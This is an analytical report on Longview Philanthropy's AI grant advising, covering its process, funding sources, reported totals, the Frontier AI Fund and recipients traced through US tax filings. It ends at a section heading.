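# Longview Philanthropy's AI grant recommendations to private donors and the sums directed

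## How Longview advises donors and recommends AI grants

Longview Philanthropy is a non-profit that gives wealthy people free advice on where to donate. It runs two grantmaking programs, one on artificial intelligence and one on nuclear weapons policy. The AI program supports AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies and states build and use those systems.

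Natalie Cargill, a former London barrister, founded Longview in 2018. Simran Dhaliwal, the chief executive, coordinates its research, grantmaking and advising. Cargill was also president for a time, according to an older profile, EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*. Katie Hearsum is now president, and the current staff list, Longview Philanthropy's *About*, names Cargill only as founder. Michael Aird directs the AI program, and Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear program. Longview had about 25 staff in spring 2026 and planned to have more than 35 by the end of the year, according to its job advertisement, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* (2026).

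### Three routes for a donor's money

A grant recommendation is a written case for funding a named project. A donor can act on one by paying the recipient directly, in which case the donor makes the final choice and the money never enters Longview's accounts.

A donor can also pay into a private fund, a pool of major donors' money that Longview's staff spend at their own discretion. The main one for AI work is the Frontier AI Fund, launched in the last quarter of 2024. Reports on the private funds go only to the donors. Longview Philanthropy said at the end of 2025 that this privacy lets it back "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Staff decide which projects suit a fund and which to offer to individual donors, a duty listed in Longview Philanthropy's job advertisement *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025).

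The third route is the full advisory service. Well before any grant, Longview teaches the donor about AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, introduces them to experts and other philanthropists, and develops a giving strategy for them. It then recommends grants, checks recipients and reports on results. The money still goes through one of the other two routes, so the full service differs in how far Longview shapes the donor's view of the problem beforehand.

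The service a donor gets depends mostly on how much they give. Longview's core clients give more than $1 million a year and may go on to give far more. It particularly seeks donors on the scale of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires publicly promise to give away most of their wealth. In the first half of 2025, Longview added a lighter service for people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI projects and already understand the case for AI risk philanthropy. These donors got an introductory call, access to the AI team's top recommendations and entry to the Frontier AI Fund. The announcement dates from between February and June, since it mentions a February event as past and gives a slightly lower total for the fund than the June job advertisement.

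By the end of 2025, access to Longview's private funds had become its "primary offering" to donors above $100,000. Its current homepage, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, mentions tailored recommendations only for those giving over $1 million a year. Donors between those two levels are now more likely to let Longview's staff choose projects for them.

### One grant from longlist to follow-up

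The *Grantmaking* page on Longview Philanthropy's website gives the fullest public description of the process. To illustrate the steps with an invented example, suppose a four-person non-profit wants $800,000 over two years to find out whether inspectors could tell from a data center's electricity use alone whether its chips are training a large AI model.

The project first has to fall in a field that Longview wants to fund. Staff look for neglected problems where money can make quick progress and a solution would matter greatly, then for the sub-fields where more funding would help most. They draw up a longlist of projects in those sub-fields from their own research and a network of outside experts. They then work out what they would need to know before recommending each of the most promising ones.

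Staff investigate a grant in two stages. In the first, they ask what the grant's largest effects would be, which premises the case depends on, how able the key people are, what similar work has achieved, how cost-effective the grant looks, and how it could fail or do harm. They also ask what would happen if Longview recommended nothing. For the electricity project, much would depend on whether a data center's operator could disguise the signal by running dummy work on the chips, and on whether publishing the method would teach operators how to evade it. In the second stage, staff settle the open questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions.

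Longview recommends the grant if at least two team members then consider it exceptional. The rule doesn't include a score or a cost-effectiveness threshold.

The donor receives a written report that opens with a summary of how the grant would lead to results. It then gives the main premises and evidence, the strongest argument against the grant, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking progress. In the invented example, the argument against might be that no government has asked for such a tool and that someone determined to cheat could defeat it. The predictions might be a 70% chance of a working prototype within 18 months and a 20% chance of a trial by a government or an AI company within three years, and the donor can decline the grant if 20% seems too low.

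If the donor agrees, Longview checks the recipient's governance and legal registration and asks about any large organizational changes ahead. The donor then pays, perhaps through a foundation or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which the donor directs gifts), or Longview pays from one of its own funds. The recipient signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions. At regular check-ins, Longview's staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it has performed against expectations, and whether they would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

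The only detailed outside check on how closely Longview's practice follows this is three years old. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, examined Longview for Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and researches where they should give. Townsend and a colleague had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of Longview's own past grants or investigations, as well as material on its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. They judged the process solid, and in almost every public-fund case where they could see the internal reasoning, it covered the grant's downsides. However, Giving What We Can had close ties to Longview. It had started the public fund in 2022 and asked Longview to run it, and the two organizations belonged to the same legal entity at the time of the evaluation. The evaluation also took only about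 ten researcher-days.

Even so, Townsend found that Longview's work fell short of the model in some ways. Forecasts were an optional part of an investigation, and Longview checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant. In one older case, Townsend could compare the forecasts with public information, and the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected. The depth of reasoning varied widely, largely in line with grant size, and at least one file contained very little explanation of the amount granted.

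Townsend also noted that Longview had no fixed bar for funding. Staff ranked the available projects informally and funded those at the top. Longview said that a formal metric takes a lot of work to maintain, and that with few grants its staff could keep the comparisons in their heads. It said it would consider a change if its volume grew too large for that. Longview's totals show that its volume has since grown several times over, but its published test for funding is still the judgment of two colleagues.

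Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), a job advertisement from June, allows for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted". That may be sensible for a small grant with a deadline, but donors cannot assume that every recommendation has been fully investigated, and should ask how long staff spent on it.

### Whether the money fills a gap

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. A private donor with $200,000 might reasonably wonder which work still needs funding.

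Longview Philanthropy said in its 2025 announcement that the largest donors leave particular gaps. They are unlikely to pay the whole cost of some projects. Other projects need, or can only legally or practically accept, money from a certain kind of donor, such as one in a particular country. Others would be more resilient with more separate donors. Longview wrote that gaps like these can make a marginal donation "several times more valuable than funding from existing donors", but gave no calculation to support this.

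Better evidence comes from the funder whose gaps these are. Below Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, a commenter who has picked grants for another AI safety funder named five organizations that could absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why they still had room if Coefficient Giving had more money than it could place. The post's author gave four reasons why a good organization can remain short of funds:

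- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could spend more usefully, but the extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar for returns.
- Its room for more funding is recent, and Coefficient Giving cannot reinvestigate every recipient every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue, and no one has time to look at it soon.

These cases do not all support Longview's argument equally. Where an organization wants independence from its main funder, a private gift helps in a way that no amount of Coefficient Giving's money could. Where the work falls below the bar, the gift funds something that would otherwise go unfunded, but the donor is backing Longview's judgment against that of a larger, more experienced team. In the last two cases, the project may well get its money later anyway, so the gift mostly makes the funding arrive sooner.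 That could be very valuable in a field that moves this fast, but it is a smaller claim than saying the project would otherwise never be funded.

If there is a 60% chance that Coefficient Giving would have paid the $800,000 for the invented electricity project within the year, the private donor on average adds $320,000 to the project and frees $480,000 in Coefficient Giving's budget. Coefficient Giving describes its biggest constraint as "people, not funding", and according to the recruitment post, millions can sit in an account for another year for lack of a grantmaker. In that situation, the freed $480,000 achieves little in the short run, though it would do good elsewhere if the budget were tight. Longview's investigation helps more, because it saves Coefficient Giving's staff from doing the same work. Longview may therefore contribute as much through its staff's time as through its donors'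 money.

Some gaps in AI safety work have little to do with money. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says most of the missing work is missing because funders receive no promising applications for it. Closing such gaps takes active grantmaking, which means deciding what is missing and recruiting people to build it. Longview's 2026 job advertisement lists this as part of the role, including headhunting founders for new organizations.

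To show that a donation would not have happened anyway, Longview would need evidence about both the project and the donor. A refusal or partial award from Coefficient Giving before the private gift would be good evidence that the project needed the money, as would a legal bar on accepting Coefficient Giving's funds. Longview could get better evidence by following the projects it investigated and liked but found no donor for. If most were fully funded a year later, that would suggest such projects can usually find money elsewhere. The donor, meanwhile, might have given to AI safety without any advice, or to something just as good. The donor's giving before meeting Longview would be useful evidence of this.

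Longview's published process only partly addresses what would happen without a grant. Staff ask this before recommending the grant, when they can only guess, and none of the questions listed for later check-ins covers it. Townsend saw plenty of indirect signs that Longview coordinates with other funders but did not check detailed examples, and saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and left unfunded. The evaluation concluded that the public fund often paid for projects that someone else would have funded, including Longview's own private donors. Those donors' gifts are harder to judge because Giving What We Can says on its page *Longview Philanthropy* that it has evaluated Longview only as a grantmaker, which leaves out the advising that it calls the source of most of Longview's impact.

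### Who pays for the free advice

Other donors cover Longview's running costs. The EA Forum profile lists Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert, along with unnamed individuals and foundations. Rockefeller also sits on the board of Longview's US charity, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*.

Open Philanthropy has recommended between $19 million and $20 million in support for Longview over two rounds. In December 2023 it recommended four grants for operating costs, worth about $4.0 million together, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — General Support*. A much bigger grant followed in October 2024. Open Philanthropy's description of that grant gives the amount as $15,162,840, while its list of grants to Longview gives $15,961,273. A later top-up would explain the difference. The December 2023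 total grew in that way, from an earlier Open Philanthropy figure of about $3.3 million for three grants. Open Philanthropy gives no end date for the October 2024 money, so its share of Longview's yearly budget is hard to work out.

Longview describes everything it offers as "free-of-charge, independent", and Giving What We Can says that Longview's independent vetting reduces recipients' reliance on a few funders. But if a non-profit finds a second donor through Longview in order to depend less on Coefficient Giving, that donor's adviser is itself partly funded by Coefficient Giving. Even without instructions, Longview's staff could be somewhat reluctant to back a project that Coefficient Giving had rejected, or a group that criticizes it.

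Two facts suggest the worry is limited. The operating grants pay for Longview's work, while the money for projects comes from private donors, who can turn down any recommendation. Coefficient Giving also has little to gain from an adviser that copies its choices, since by its own account money from other sources is scarcer. However, another funder had referred one of the public-fund grants that Townsend examined to Longview, and Longview's staff consulted the project's previous funder about the case for it. Such coordination is sensible, but it makes Longview's judgment less independent of other funders' views. The best evidence of its independence from Coefficient Giving would be a count of the projects Longview recommended after Coefficient Giving had considered and declined them.

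## How much money Longview says it has directed to AI

Longview says it had directed more than $166 million across all its causes by April 2026, and that more than $60 million went to AI safety in 2025. Most of these figures come from job advertisements and short posts, where Longview has good reason to look large and growing and doesn't need to explain how it calculated them. Higher totals for AI circulated in mid-2026, reaching $266 million by June, and are hard to reconcile with the earlier figures.

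### Totals for all causes

The totals in the first table combine AI, nuclear weapons and Longview's other work. Two of the advertisements, the one for an operations analyst cited earlier and Longview Philanthropy's *People Operations Associate* (2026), appeared within weeks of each other in spring 2026. One figure for 2025 comes from a Longview staff member's post, cited in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds AI safety work for people seeking or giving money.

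| Date | Period covered | Amount | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Since founding in 2018 | Over $120 million | "directly influenced or moved" | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| November 2025 | 2025 so far | Over $50 million | "directed" | Longview Philanthropy, forum post |
| End of 2025 | 2025 | Over $60 million | "directed" | Staff member's post, via the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
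| April 2026 | Past seven years | Over $166 million | "advised on or directly deployed" | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| Spring 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | About $100 million | "directed" | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| Spring 2026 | 2025 | Over $70 million | "directed", also "advised on" | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| Spring 2026 | 2026 (aim) | About $200 million | "move" | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |

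These figures are fairly consistent. About $100 million up to 2024 plus a little over $70 million in 2025 makes roughly $170 million, close to the $166 million in the other spring advertisement. The 2025 figure rose from $50 million to $70 million partly because the first version left out December. Late paperwork could explain some of the rest of the increase.

The staff member also said that the 2025 total was more than twice the 2024 total, which implies that Longview directed roughly $30 million in 2024. In June 2025, Longview hoped to eventually direct more than $100 million a year, and by the following spring it was aiming for twice that in 2026.

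### What "directed" covers

In the spring 2026 advertisement for an operations analyst, Longview says that it "directed" more than $70 million in 2025 and, a few lines later, that it "advised on" the same money. So a gift can count as directed if Longview gave advice about it, regardless of who made the decision or paid. The phrase from June 2025, "directly influenced or moved", is at least as broad.

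Longview doesn't explain in any of the advertisements how much advice it must give before it counts a gift. In the invented example of the $800,000 project on data centers' electricity use, few people would object to Longview counting the whole sum if the donor had never heard of the project and paid after reading Longview's report. But if the donor had already chosen the project and only wanted Longview to check the recipient's legal registration, Longview would still have advised on the gift, though it would have changed very little.

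Pledges are also ambiguous. If the donor promises $800,000 over two years and has paid half, Longview could record either $800,000 or $400,000, and the advertisements don't show which. Longview used its clearest verb in 2025, when it wrote that more than $60 million "was deployed to AI safety". This suggests that recipients have received the money, though a donor's payment into a fund might also count.

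The money Longview pays out itself is the easiest part of the total to trace, and it is fairly small. The Frontier AI Fund paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, up to September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. At that pace it would pay out about $15 million in a year, or a quarter of the AI money Longview reported for 2025. Longview's public fund adds little to the total. It has granted just over $3.5 million since August 2022, and Longview is now closing it, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026). Donors presumably paid most of the remainder directly, and an outsider can trace those payments only if the donor or the recipient discloses them.

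### One gift in two totals

A donor and an adviser can both honestly report the same gift. If a family foundation gives a project $800,000 on Longview's recommendation, the foundation includes it in its giving for the year and Longview includes it in the money it has directed. Adding the two totals together counts the gift twice, as $1.6 million.

Private funds make the total slightly harder to interpret. Longview could reasonably count a donation either when the donor pays it into the fund or when the fund pays it out, but a total that mixes the two methods could count some money twice or miss it. Joint funds can also make the total unclear. Longview wrote in November 2025 that its nuclear team had co-launched a $10 million consortium, but it did not say whether its 2025 total included all $10 million or only the part from its own donors.

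The bulletin's author warns that some money may appear in more than one row of its table of funders, such as Coefficient Giving's support for BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants. The author expects this to make little difference to the overall picture, and that seems right for most of the table. But Longview's row is more likely than most to include money counted elsewhere, because nearly all its money belongs to other people, some of whom may have rows of their own.

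Counting money by its original donor can avoid counting the same dollar twice. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, traces the funding of groups that warn of AI catastrophe to its original donors. Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a small circle of philanthropists had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The circle includes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. This method doesn't show what advisers did, because a gift that Longview recommended would appear under the donor's name, or not at all if the donor stayed anonymous.

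### Totals for AI alone

The AI-only figures are fewer and mostly second-hand. Two are in the bulletin, taken from a running total on Longview's website. A third comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an early June 2026 newsletter article about the funding of independent AI safety groups.

| Date | Period covered | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Running total | $89 million | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
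| April 2026 | 2025 | Over $60 million | Longview Philanthropy, job advertisement |
| Early June 2026 | Running total | $198 million | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| June 2026 | Running total | $266 million | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Summer 2026 | 2026 (estimate) | $350 million | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

The $89 million figure is puzzling. If more than $60 million of it went out in 2025, at most $29 million went to AI in the previous seven years, when Longview directed about $100 million across all causes. AI's share would then have risen from less than a third in those years to about 85% in 2025. That is possible, since Longview also funded work on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and its donors may have turned to AI suddenly. Alternatively, the website may have been out of date at the end of 2025 and missing many of that year's gifts.

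The $198 million should also be treated with caution. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes it as money "toward AI risk reduction", but the article uses another total inconsistently. It gives $336 million first as Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding since 2017, then as that funder's grants to all causes since 2011. In a job advertisement, Open Philanthropy (2025) put its grants to all causes at more than $4.8 billion. Still, the $198 million falls between the two website figures in the bulletin, so it probably came from the same running total.

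If so, the total rose by $68 million within June, about as much as Longview reported for AI in all of 2025. One or two very large gifts could explain the increase. Alternatively, Longview might update the total in batches, or the newsletter might have used an old figure. In either of these last two cases, the dates when the total changed are a poor guide to when the money moved.

### The $350 million estimate for 2026

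The bulletin subtracts the $89 million at the end of 2025 from the $266 million in June to get $177 million for the first half of the year. It then doubles that to $354 million for the full year and rounds down to $350 million. The bulletin also says Longview "already has tripled" its giving. This appears to rest on the same subtraction, because $177 million is almost three times the bulletin's $60 million for 2025, so it isn't separate evidence.

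If the $89 million was out of date, the first-half figure is too high, but the possible error is limited. Longview had directed about $170 million to all causes by the end of 2025, and roughly $10 million of the 2025 money went to causes other than AI, so the AI total at that point was at most about $160 million. Starting from $160 million gives $106 million for the first half of 2026 and $212 million for the full year. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that all the money directed before 2025 went to AI. If half did, the starting point is $110 million and the 2026 estimate is $312 million.

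The June total might also cover every cause. Subtracting $170 million from $266 million leaves $96 million. Doubling that gives $192 million, close to Longview's aim of about $200 million. The match offers some support for this reading, but the newsletter's wording counts against it, and the bulletin treated the number as AI money. Longview's more recent pages don't settle the question, since its homepage showed no running total in August 2026 and its staff page gave no sums in November.

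Doubling the first-half total is a weak way to estimate a full year, and in 2025 it would have given much too low a figure. In June 2025, Longview reported having directed over $120 million since its founding, about $20 million more than its total through 2024. It directed over $70 million in 2025 as a whole. On these rounded figures, about $50 million came after June, and doubling the first half would have predicted $40 million for the year. A similar pattern in 2026 would put the year well above $350 million, but if a single donor caused the jump in June, the second half could easily be smaller than the first.

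Longview's stated aim of $200 million is a better figure to quote for 2026 than $350 million, which is an outsider's guess that could be wrong by $150 million or more. The growth is less doubtful because, if the $266 million figure is right, Longview directed nearly $100 million in six months even on the lowest of these readings, which is more than it reported for all of 2025.

Little is public about who gave the extra money. Longview links part of its growth in 2025 to donors who already accepted the case for AI risk and wanted help to give better, faster or more. It also sought new donors by hosting events for finance professionals in December 2024 and employees of a tech company in February 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors*. Longview was pleased with both events but did not say what anyone gave afterward. The bulletin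 reported few signs of new money in the field as a whole, saying that AI's growing prominence had yet to bring in many dollars from "people who are newly converted". If the same is true of Longview, most of the increase would have come from existing donors giving much more.

### Longview and other funders

Coefficient Giving directs far more money to AI than Longview does. By the bulletin's count, its published AI safety grants for 2025 numbered 226 and totaled about $400 million, between six and seven times Longview's AI total for the year. The count excludes unpublished grants, so the real gap may have been wider. According to Open Philanthropy, the Coefficient Giving team that funds technical safety research made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. The team's expected 2025 total was about twice what Longview reported for all its AI work that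 year.

The bulletin compares its 2026 estimate of $350 million for Longview with $1 billion for Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advertisement that it expected to move around $1 billion across its AI and biosecurity funds together, so its AI grants alone would come to less. Even compared with the full $1 billion, Longview's total would be about a fifth as large if it met its own aim, and about a third as large on the bulletin's estimate.

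Longview Philanthropy wrote in April 2026 that moving $200 million would make it the second-largest funder of AI safety. It already held that place in 2025, according to the bulletin's numbers. The next largest funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, at $35 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, at $30 million.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, may give more to AI safety in 2026 than Longview directs. By the bulletin's count, the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the author expects it to give $250 million in 2026. That would be more than Longview's total if Longview directs $200 million, but less if it directs $350 million. The ranking also depends on what counts as AI safety, because the foundation's program includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November,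 Longview was describing its AI and nuclear programs only as "two of the largest" in their fields.

Staff numbers offer a rough check on the higher estimate. The bulletin lists 13 full-time staff for Longview's AI work and 70 for Coefficient Giving's. If Longview moved $350 million in a year, that would average about $27 million per staff member, compared with about $15 million if it moved $200 million. Coefficient Giving puts its average at more than $10 million per grantmaker. The higher estimate is feasible if much of the money came as a few very large gifts, since a $20 million grant does not necessarily take ten times as long to investigate as a $2 million one.

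## The Frontier AI Fund and the recipients that are publicly known

The Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. These figures come from a page on Longview Philanthropy's website, and as of June 2026 none of the 18 were listed there. US tax filings list some organizations that received AI grants from Longview, but don't show which of its funds the grants came from.

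### The fund's first nine months

The fund had raised $8.6 million by early 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy. A job advertisement in June gave the total as about $9 million, so more than half of the $20 million arrived in roughly the next three months. One or two large gifts could explain the increase, but Longview hasn't described the donors. At the end of September the fund still held $8.9 million, perhaps because the money had come in late or because Longview wanted cash ready for urgent grants.

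The fund pays for research, engineering, communications, advocacy and field-building (recruiting and training people to work in AI safety). It aims to influence how companies develop the most advanced AI systems and how governments regulate them. Longview can use the fund to respond to urgent opportunities, start new organizations or expand those it rates most highly. These activities cover almost everything people do in AI safety, and there is no public breakdown of the spending, so a donor who likes technical research but dislikes political advocacy can't look up how much went to each.

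The $11.1 million averages about $617,000 for each of the 18 organizations. A few large recipients could account for most of the money, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical organization received. If two organizations received $3 million each, the other 16 would average about $319,000. Some organizations may also have received several grants, in which case the average grant would be smaller.

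By August 2026, Longview Philanthropy had removed both dollar figures from the page but kept the count of 18 organizations. Longview may have thought the figures too old, since they were almost a year out of date, but it didn't replace them with newer ones. Anyone considering a gift of more than $100,000 can ask for the fund's first report on its grants, but everyone else has less information than they did in June.

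### Recipients named in US tax filings

Longview Philanthropy says it consists of two legal entities, a non-profit company in the UK and a charity in the US. US charities have to file yearly tax returns that list their larger grants to American organizations. Kindora, a service that helps non-profits find funders, has extracted two sets of grants from the US charity's returns. The older set has five grants totaling $455,128, and the newer one has 15 totaling about $6.19 million.

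Kindora's dates are doubtful. It dates the older set to 2025, but Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a profile from a similar service, dates the same five grants to 2024. If Kindora's labels are a year too late, the newer set, labeled 2026, covers 2025. Kindora also cites Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, as the source of the newer set, but classifies Longview as a public charity, which would file a different form. The two services agree on the amounts they both list, so the sums are more reliable than the years.

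Eight of the 15 newer grants appear to be for AI work. All details in this table come from Kindora, and each grant is probably from 2025.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $1,600,000 | General support |
| RAND Corporation | $1,300,000 | General support |
| MATS Research | $1,052,000 | Expanding a training program for early-career AI safety researchers |
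| Rethink Priorities | $403,983 | Research and related work on AI systems |
| Foundation for Secure AI | $400,000 | General support |
| Neuromatch | $310,000 | A training program for early-career AI safety researchers |
| University of Pennsylvania | $240,000 | A fellowship developing neuroscientific methods for assessing AI systems |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) | $173,000 | General support |

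These grants total about $5.5 million, and the three largest make up 72% of that. The mean is about $685,000 but the median is about $402,000, so the mean is a poor guide to the size of a typical grant here. The RAND grant is the least certain to belong in this group, because RAND studies many subjects besides AI and the grant's only stated purpose is general support. Of the other seven grants in the set, five went to work on nuclear weapons, biotechnology or peace and security. The other two, $50,000 to Future Tech Insights and $10,000 to the Center for Responsible Innovation, have no stated purpose beyond general support.

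Some of this money may have come from the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), Longview's public fund, but most of it can't have. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) reported that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million to the fund that year, which is less than Horizon's grant alone. Even if Longview spent all of that on the AI grants in the table, about $4 million would have to come from elsewhere, most likely its private funds.

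Longview Philanthropy described the public fund's six 2025 grants by type of work. The types included bringing talent into government and evaluating what AI systems can do, so part of Horizon's or METR's money may have come from that fund. The training programs at MATS and Neuromatch don't fit any of the descriptions, so those two are the clearest examples of private money. The Frontier AI Fund is the most likely source for both, though a single donor could also have paid through the US charity. The Pennsylvania fellowship more likely belongs to Longview's separate program on digital minds.

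### The five grants from 2024

The older set probably contains little or no private money. Three of its five grants aim to improve AI governance in Europe: $219,000 to Rethink Priorities, $51,000 to Players Philanthropy Fund and $18,843 to the AI Objectives Institute. The other two are $116,285 to Horizon for general support and $50,000 to Pacific Forum International for a US-China dialogue.

These closely resemble the grants on the public fund's list for 2024. That year Longview Philanthropy reported $733,000 from the fund for six European civil society groups helping to draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, $150,000 for Horizon and $50,000 for Pacific Forum. The Pacific Forum grant matches exactly. The European grants match in purpose, and American organizations may have received some of that money on behalf of European groups.

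The match is incomplete. Horizon's grant is about $34,000 smaller in the tax filing, perhaps because Longview paid it in parts. Longview also marked the Pacific Forum project as jointly supported by the public fund and private partners. The source of the $455,128 is therefore uncertain, but the best guess is that most of it came from the public fund.

The same public list provides evidence of private AI grants in 2023. That year, the public fund gave $110,000 to Harvard University for research on language models' beliefs and guardrails, and $220,000 to METR for automated tests of AI systems. Longview marked both projects as having received additional money from either its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or a partner acting on its recommendation. Since neither project concerns nuclear weapons, a private partner probably provided the extra money. Longview didn't name the partners or give the amounts.

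### Why tax records miss most of the money

The $455,128 is about 1.5% of the roughly $30 million that Longview's statements imply for 2024. The newer set accounts for about 9% of the more than $70 million Longview reported for 2025. The share grew because Longview's US charity began paying much larger grants itself, but its lists still omit more than nine-tenths of the money.

Most of the gap comes from how donors pay. If a family foundation pays for the hypothetical $800,000 project on data centers' electricity use, the grant appears in the foundation's tax return, where the foundation has no reason to mention Longview. If the money comes from a donor-advised fund, the grant appears in the return of the organization that runs the fund, among thousands of other grants and without the donor's name. Longview's own return would list the project only if Longview's US charity paid for it.

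The US charity's record is also short. *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, an online profile of the charity, dates its tax exemption to February 2024 and lists revenue of $10.0 million, without giving a year. If the figure is for 2024, the charity granted less than 5% of that revenue, which would fit a year when the Frontier AI Fund had just started collecting money.

Even some of the public fund's grants are missing from both sets of tax-filing grants, including two from 2024: $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American one. Kindora's lists contain only US recipients, which could explain why the British grant is missing but not the American one. Another organization may have paid the Council, possibly Giving What We Can, which collected the public fund's donations.

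UK filings don't supply the missing information. Longview's British company filed micro-company accounts for 2023, according to Companies House's *LONGVIEW INC. LTD*, and such accounts don't have to list grants. Endole's company profile, *Longview INC. Ltd*, still classes the company as micro after its 2024 accounts, with turnover under £1 million.

This leaves at least half of the Frontier AI Fund's money untraced. Even if the fund paid all eight AI grants in the table before the end of September 2025, they would account for $5.5 million of its $11.1 million and eight of its 18 recipients.

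### Private reports and the case for disclosure

Longview argues, with some justification, that private reports let it support riskier or confidential projects. A blunt assessment of a founder's ability to run an organization would be hard to write if the founder's future employers could read it. People working on sensitive diplomacy may not want to disclose who pays them. Some good projects are also hard to explain, which made them a poor fit for Longview's public fund, because its grants needed a "compelling and transparent case" that many kinds of donors would appreciate.

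But the tax filings weaken the argument for withholding every name. When Longview's US charity pays an American organization, the recipient and the amount become public after a delay. Readers can learn that MATS received $1,052,000, for example, but not what Longview expected the money to achieve. Several recipients in the table are also established institutions that are unlikely to need secrecy. Longview could name such recipients in its own reports, leave out the sensitive ones, and keep its candid assessments private.

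Outsiders cannot judge the results of the 18 organizations in the Frontier AI Fund, because only the people who receive the fund's reports can compare those results with Longview's forecasts. By contrast, Longview's 2024 report on its public fund covered what the previous year's grants had produced. One of those grants was $100,000 to FAR.AI, a research group that found vulnerabilities in a superhuman AI system.

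Secrecy also makes it harder to test whether the money fills gaps that other funders leave. With a list of recipients and dates, an outsider could check how many recipients already had grants from Coefficient Giving or received one soon afterward. Coefficient Giving's money can also reach projects through Longview. Outsiders know of one such case because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a $770,076 grant to Longview for AI policy development at the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

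Conflicts of interest are also a concern, because many people in the field have worked for one another. Aidan O'Gara, the program officer now listed as the contact on the fund's page, previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. That background is useful for a grantmaker, and there is no public evidence that the fund has paid any of these groups. If it has, outsiders have no way to find out whether O'Gara took part in the decision, although donors who receive the reports can ask.

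An independent evaluator could check much of this without making the reports public, as Townsend did in 2023 with a few of Longview's older grants. A new evaluation could examine all 18 recipients on the same confidential terms.

Little outside opinion on the fund has been published so far. In a comment on Longview's November 2025 forum post, one person endorsed the fund and predicted that it would give to AI safety charities where extra money does a lot of good. The same commenter declined to endorse Longview's Digital Sentience Fund. The comment gives no evidence about the Frontier AI Fund's past grants.

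Longview Philanthropy is closing the public fund because running one well takes sustained attention, and Longview sees advising major donors as its main strength. It plans to publish a last report on the fund's grants in late 2026. After that, unless Longview changes its policy on the private funds, most new information about recipients will have to come from tax returns, the recipients themselves or donors who choose to speak.

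## How the AI priorities and staff changed from 2022 to 2026

In mid-2022, Longview did not yet name AI as one of its focus areas. By November 2026, ten people worked in its AI program, and Longview had invited proposals on chip hardware, digital minds and the concentration of power. These invitations are the best public evidence of what Longview wants to fund, because it explains its reasoning in them at length and reports on its private grants only to donors.

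### The "Beneficial AI" program

In July 2022, the EA Forum profile listed Longview's focus areas as reducing existential risk, researching which global problems matter most, and reforming institutions to protect future generations. Longview had started a nuclear program in December 2021. It was also looking for one grantmaker to cover other existential risks.

A later version of the profile made emerging technology the core priority and listed "Beneficial AI" alongside biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The AI work consisted of developing expertise, refining policy and expanding technical safety research.

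Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* makes the case for working on AI and relies on a 2022 survey of AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave a 14% chance that the result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A minority of very worried respondents can raise an average like this, so the typical researcher may have been less pessimistic.

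Longview concluded that developers needed to learn how to build AI systems that reliably pursue their users' goals, and that companies and governments needed to coordinate so that everyone adopted the solutions. Policy was therefore part of the program early on. But Longview didn't single out any technology, law or country, and almost any AI safety project could have fitted these broad aims.

### The OECD project and the first specialist hire

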